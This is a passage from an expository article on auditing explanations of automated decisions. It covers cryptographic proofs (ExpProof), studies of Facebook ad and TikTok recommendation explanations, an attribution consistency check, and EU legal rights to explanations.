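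The paper reports that hiding the selection often roughly doubles the probability of detecting a lie, but this probably overstates the gain. Its theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with high probability, but the paper calculates detection rates as if the provider needed that many. The number includes a safety margin because a random selection may look less fair than the full set. In all seven settings tested, this margin is larger than the gap the auditor allows, so the provider couldn't meet the theorem's condition even by removing its gap completely. The provider was trying to hide only half of its gap. Removing all of it would take twice as many false answers, which may explain the doubling.

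A normal approximation gives a smaller gain for the comparison of defendants by race in the COMPAS data, the setting with the largest gap. There, the provider needs only about 20% more false answers to have its intended 80% chance of passing. If the auditor has ten canaries and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, hiding the selection raises the detection rate from 20% to 24%. Twice as many false answers would have raised it to 37%.

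Both papers test decisions rather than attributions, so they don't show how well a neighbour check would work against a provider who adapts to it. An auditor could also use hidden selection for explanations by asking for a letter to every candidate. This would make it harder to forge only the letters that the auditor reads. It wouldn't help against the constant (+1, −1, 0), because the lender makes that change in every letter.

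A provider can also limit the number of queries. At 100 queries a day, the earlier audit of 150 letters with 400 queries each would take 600 days. An auditor with a copy of the model has no such limit, and the provider can't see the auditor's queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a third-party auditor with more access the only way forward, though they don't specify what kind of access it needs. With a copy of the loan model, an auditor could change the group of every past applicant and count how many decisions change. The auditor would still need to confirm that the lender uses this model.

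### Proof that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography can provide this link without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters but keeps them secret. The provider publishes the commitment before any applications arrive. It then sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the decision and explanation came from the committed model, without disclosing anything else about its parameters.

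LIME draws random neighbours, so a provider could run it repeatedly and send the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the provider commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another. The two numbers together determine the neighbours, so neither side can choose them. The proof covers the model's answers for these neighbours and the calculation of the explanation. The provider also has to commit to LIME's settings or publish them, so it can't change them for individual customers.

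Creating a proof for a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes on three standard datasets, including Adult and German Credit. Checking the proof took 0.12 seconds, and it was no larger than 13 KB. A variant of LIME that first searches for the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost 5 minutes per proof. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times may not be typical of larger models. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 letters would take about ten days on the experiment's server.

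Yadav and colleagues criticise consistency checks because they leave the customer to collect many other people's decisions and explanations. With ExpProof, B can check a single letter. The lender could no longer forge the letter, explain a different model or add a constant to every explanation. Rare forgeries would fail too, because every recipient can check their own letter instead of relying on a sample. But the provider has to cooperate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes cryptographic audits as more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary ones, and says they have yet to be adopted.

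The proof also doesn't show that the committed model is free of manipulation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a biased model to produce harmless explanations and then truthfully prove that these came from the model. LIME's artificial neighbours make this possible. Yadav and colleagues suggest also proving how the provider trained the model, but leave this to other research. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds a similar limit in audits where several parties calculate a fairness measure together. A proof can show that they calculated it correctly, but not that an auditor's inputs reflect the model's real answers.

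Neighbour checks are therefore still useful after the cryptographic proofs have been verified, and they become more reliable. A and B could confirm that the same model made both decisions by checking that their proofs refer to the same commitment. They could also rule out different LIME settings as the reason their explanations disagree. The lender could then blame only the randomness of LIME or the behaviour of the model itself. A and B can reduce the randomness by asking for more neighbours in each explanation, and an auditor can test the model's behaviour by changing B's group and resubmitting the file.

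## What has been observed in deployed systems

Facebook offers users a short explanation of why they see an ad, and TikTok does the same for recommended videos. Researchers have collected these explanations and checked whether they were true. Both services write these explanations as sentences, so an auditor has no attributions to add up or rank. But many users receive the same sentence, which makes exact matches easy to find.

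### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

A user who clicked "Why am I seeing this?" next to a Facebook ad usually got an explanation in two parts. The first gave a reason, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second listed other possible reasons, such as the user's age and location.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used a browser extension to collect ads and their explanations from 35 volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives. They collected 26,173 ads over five months. Facebook usually stopped delivering explanations after about ten requests an hour, so the extension had to space out its requests. At that rate, collecting 26,173 explanations would take 35 volunteers about 75 hours each.

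The researchers couldn't tell from these explanations alone whether Facebook was telling the truth, because only Facebook and the advertiser know which users the advertiser asked for. They therefore ran 135 ad campaigns of their own, for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, aimed at audiences that included their volunteers. Of these, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which produced 254 explanations that the researchers could compare with the targeting they had chosen.

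Facebook's ad explanations never named more than one of the attributes the researchers had chosen, although 51 campaigns combined two and another 28 combined three. Facebook seemed to follow a fixed rule in choosing which one to name. If the attributes were of the same type, it named the most common one, so a campaign aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would be explained by video games alone. If the types differed, demographic attributes came first, followed by interests, the advertiser's own contact lists and finally behaviour. Three campaigns excluded people with a certain attribute, and Facebook never mentioned the exclusion.

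Facebook also suggested reasons that didn't exist. The researchers chose no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation said they might want to reach people in a particular place, which was always where the recipient was at the time. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook only said that there "may" be such reasons. They suspect Facebook filled in the location automatically and don't believe it meant to mislead anyone.

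Other explanations were too vague to check. In the US, 45% of the ready-made attributes came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. When an advertiser used one, Facebook's explanation named the broker but not the attribute. Facebook also had a page showing users the interests it had inferred about them, but 97% of the 9,929 explanations on this page were imprecise. Most said only that the user had liked a page or clicked on an ad related to the interest, without naming the page or ad. The page left out the brokers' attributes. A Facebook representative had said this was deliberate, because Facebook hadn't collected the data itself.

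### What comparing recipients could reveal

The experiment included a neighbour check. In 65 of the campaigns, the ad reached more than one volunteer, and in 61 of these, every recipient got the same explanation. In the other four, the recipients had different attributes, so different explanations were to be expected. Andreou and colleagues found no evidence of inconsistency, even though Facebook was leaving out most of the reasons. Recipients can't detect an omission by comparing explanations if it is the same for everyone, as with the lender's constant change to every letter.

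The invented locations would be easier to notice. A person in Paris and another in Nice could compare their explanations of the same ad and find that they name different cities. But this wouldn't prove that the locations were invented, because an advertiser can target both cities. Differences between users were also common in the volunteers' ordinary data, where at least two people received different explanations for each of 10,936 ads.

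An auditor could use repeated explanations to estimate how much variation is normal. For 12,144 of the ads, the same volunteer saw the ad more than once, and the explanation changed for 3% of them, about 360 ads. In 55% of these, only the location was different. This leaves about 160 ads, or 1.3% of the repeated ads, with some other change. Facebook may have had honest reasons for some of these changes, because it kept updating what it had inferred about its users. On an average day, 4.3% of a volunteer's attributes changed.

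A refused loan applicant gets a letter, but people who don't see an ad get no explanation and usually don't know that the ad exists. To find an incoherent pair, an auditor would have to know who didn't receive the ad and why. Targeting is only one possible reason, because advertisers also compete in an auction for each user's attention. Andreou and colleagues usually bid about three times the suggested price, but 39 of their 135 campaigns didn't reach any volunteers.

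### Who could manipulate the explanation

Facebook's rule lets advertisers hide their real choices. An advertiser that wants to reach people with a rare and sensitive attribute can also require that they use a mobile device, which about 2 billion users did at the time. If both attributes are of the same type, Facebook will name the mobile device and leave out the sensitive attribute. Every recipient will then get the same harmless explanation.

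Andreou and colleagues warned about malicious advertisers, although Le Merrer and Trédan cite their study as suggesting that a malicious service provider could use incomplete explanations to hide its reasons. In Andreou and colleagues' scenario, Facebook applies its usual rule and the advertiser exploits it, so an auditor who examines only Facebook's software would find nothing unusual. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch such attempts when it reviews ads before publication.

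An auditor wouldn't expose the advertiser by finding people who use mobile devices but don't get the ad, because honest ads also miss a huge number of people who have the stated attribute. Facebook introduces the attribute as "one reason" and doesn't claim that everyone who has it will see the ad, so people who don't see it don't contradict the explanation.

### TikTok and the comments nobody wrote

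*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) studied TikTok using sockpuppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Depending on the experiment, the accounts liked videos, shared them, followed their creators or did none of these. The researchers knew everything each account had done, and compared TikTok's explanations with that activity and with the information about each video.

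TikTok always included certain generic reasons in its explanations, such as "This video is popular in your country". Other reasons were false. For example, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to one account with "You commented on similar videos", although that account had never commented on anything.

This is clearer evidence than Facebook's invented locations, because TikTok stated its explanation without the qualifier "may". The auditor also doesn't need a second account to refute the explanation. Users who have never commented can see for themselves that it is wrong, which B couldn't do with the forged letter.

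It is harder to show that TikTok left out a reason. If an auditor's account likes a video and TikTok never mentions it, TikTok may not have used the like. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on what influences TikTok's recommendations, then requested TikTok's records of the test accounts' activity under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The records suggested that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some experiments. Following creators through the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. The false explanation about comments doesn't have this problem, because a missing record can't explain why TikTok said an account had commented when it never had.

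Mosnar and colleagues also found that results about TikTok don't stay valid for long. An earlier study found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025, watching videos had the strongest effect. Repeating the experiments took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed. They didn't repeat the study of explanations, so the 34% figure may not describe TikTok today.

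Their method would suit a neighbour check, though. They ran accounts in pairs, and in one experiment both accounts behaved identically, which showed how much recommendations differ by chance. An auditor of explanations could run two identical accounts and a third that differs only by writing comments. If the platform told all three equally often that they had commented on similar videos, that explanation would probably not depend on comments.

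Each account in Mosnar and colleagues' experiments scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions. If two accounts had 1,000 explained videos each, and the videos were independent, a difference of about 4 percentage points from a base of 34% would be significant at the 5% level. But the videos aren't independent, because TikTok chooses each one partly based on what the account watched before. It would be safer to run several accounts of each kind and treat each account as one observation.

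### Vague, wrong or manipulated

The two studies found several kinds of bad explanation, which call for different conclusions.

| What the company told the user | What the researchers knew | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: the ad is based on data from the broker Acxiom | They had chosen one specific attribute | Vague |
| Facebook: the advertiser wants people with a certain interest | They had chosen two or three attributes | Incomplete |
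| Facebook: the advertiser may want people near you | They had chosen no location | Wrong, but only stated as a possibility |
| TikTok: you commented on similar videos | The account had never commented | Wrong |

None of this shows that a company manipulated an explanation. TikTok might, for example, use one sentence for several kinds of activity, which would be careless but not necessarily deceptive. Facebook's rule is more suspicious. Andreou and colleagues point out that a rare attribute is usually more informative to the user than a common one, but Facebook named the common one. The rule could still just be a poor way of keeping explanations short.

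Researchers could test for deliberate concealment by running campaigns that combine a sensitive attribute with a harmless but rarer one of the same type. Under its usual rule, Facebook would name the sensitive attribute. If it named the harmless one instead, and only when the other attribute was sensitive, that pattern would be hard to explain as a side effect of the rule.

Neither study used a neighbour check to catch manipulated attributions in a deployed system, and the companies provided no attributions to check. The strongest evidence depended on the researchers knowing the truth in advance, because they had chosen the ads' targets and controlled what the TikTok accounts did. An auditor can't get equivalent evidence about a lender, because it can't choose the lender's criteria.

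### Checking explanations inside a company

A company that runs a model can test its own explanations directly. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, proposes a framework for monitoring AI systems that make decisions continuously, and one part of it checks attributions. For each decision, the software takes the features with the largest attributions, removes them or resets them to a baseline value one at a time, and measures how much the prediction changes. It then compares the order of the attributions with the order of the measured effects:

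$$\text{ACS} = \frac{r_s(\mathbf{w}, \boldsymbol{\delta}) + 1}{2}$$

Here **w** contains the attributions, **δ** contains the measured effects, and *r*ₛ is their rank correlation. The score, ACS, is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are opposite. The software flags an explanation if the score is below 0.5 and changing the top feature moves the prediction by less than 0.05. Pandey describes these limits as rules of thumb that each company has to adjust.

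Pandey, an independent researcher, reports a case from a risk-scoring system that correctly identified high-risk cases. Because geography and behaviour were correlated, the explanation method consistently attributed the system's predictions to geography when the real cause was behaviour. As a result, engineers investigated the wrong feature and the audit records were misleading. Somebody discovered the error by changing geography and finding that the predictions hardly moved. Pandey gives no figures for this case and presents it as an error of the method, not a deception.

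The published test uses a simulation of the problem. In the simulated model, transaction speed has a weight of 0.55, device age 0.35 and geography 0.05.

| Explanation | Score | Effect of changing the top feature | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.907 | 0.451 | No |
| Geography wrongly first | 0.357 | 0.036 | Yes |
| Geography wrongly second | 0.901 | 0.451 | No |

A completely correct order without ties should score 1 under the printed formula, so the 0.907 probably comes from a slightly different calculation. More importantly, the check misses the error when geography ranks second, because the top feature is genuine.

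The forged letter to B, (2, −2, 0), would pass for the same reason. Resetting B's features to the baseline applicant's values one at a time changes the score by 2 points for income, 1 for tenure and 3 for group. The letter gives income and tenure equal weight and puts group last, so its ACS is only 0.07. But even if the scores were divided by 10 to resemble Pandey's scale, the effects of income and tenure would be 0.2 and 0.1, well above the limit of 0.05. The software would therefore not flag the letter, even though it leaves out the most important feature. Using the ACS alone would catch this forgery, but it would also flag more of the honest explanations.

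Comparing A and B, an incoherent pair, would add evidence that doesn't depend on these limits and would avoid the artificial inputs that a manipulated model could recognise. An outside auditor could make the comparison from the letters and application files, whereas Pandey's check requires someone who can change inputs and rerun the model. That is usually the provider, who can use the check to find honest mistakes but has little reason to expose its own deception.

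Another part of Pandey's framework measures how often an access request gets the same decision whether it arrives through a website or directly from another program. It was inspired by a system whose decisions sometimes differed between the two. A company could also record the explanations for each pair of requests to see how much they differ when the underlying case is the same. It could then treat differences between neighbours as suspicious only if they are larger than this.

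### Legal access to explanations

An outside auditor can compare explanations only if somebody has a right to them. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company whose assessment had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract. The court ruled that the company must explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

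The court also suggested that a company could explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Such explanations would make neighbour checks much easier. If the lender had to tell B what would have happened had B belonged to a different group, it would have to either admit that it would have approved the loan or make a false claim that A's approval would refute.

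Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for explanations of individual decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in lending and hiring. The company using the system would have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation would not necessarily include attributions, and a sentence such as "your tenure was the main reason" may commit the company to very little.

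Both rules give rights to individuals, so B can ask for B's explanation but not for A's. To compare them, applicants have to find each other and pool their letters, as Andreou and colleagues' volunteers did with their ads. To show how similar they are, they also need their application files. Mosnar and colleagues' data requests show how an auditor can check what a company recorded about an account. Applicants could also request the data a lender holds about them.

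For social media, the EU's Digital Services Act offers ways to collect data on a larger scale. Article 37, which Mosnar and colleagues cite, requires independent audits of very large platforms. Article 40 allows approved researchers to request data from these platforms to study risks to society. With a platform's records, researchers could compare the explanations many users received with what the platform knew about them, without recruiting volunteers or running fake accounts. But the Act applies to online services such as platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help A and B get their files from a bank.
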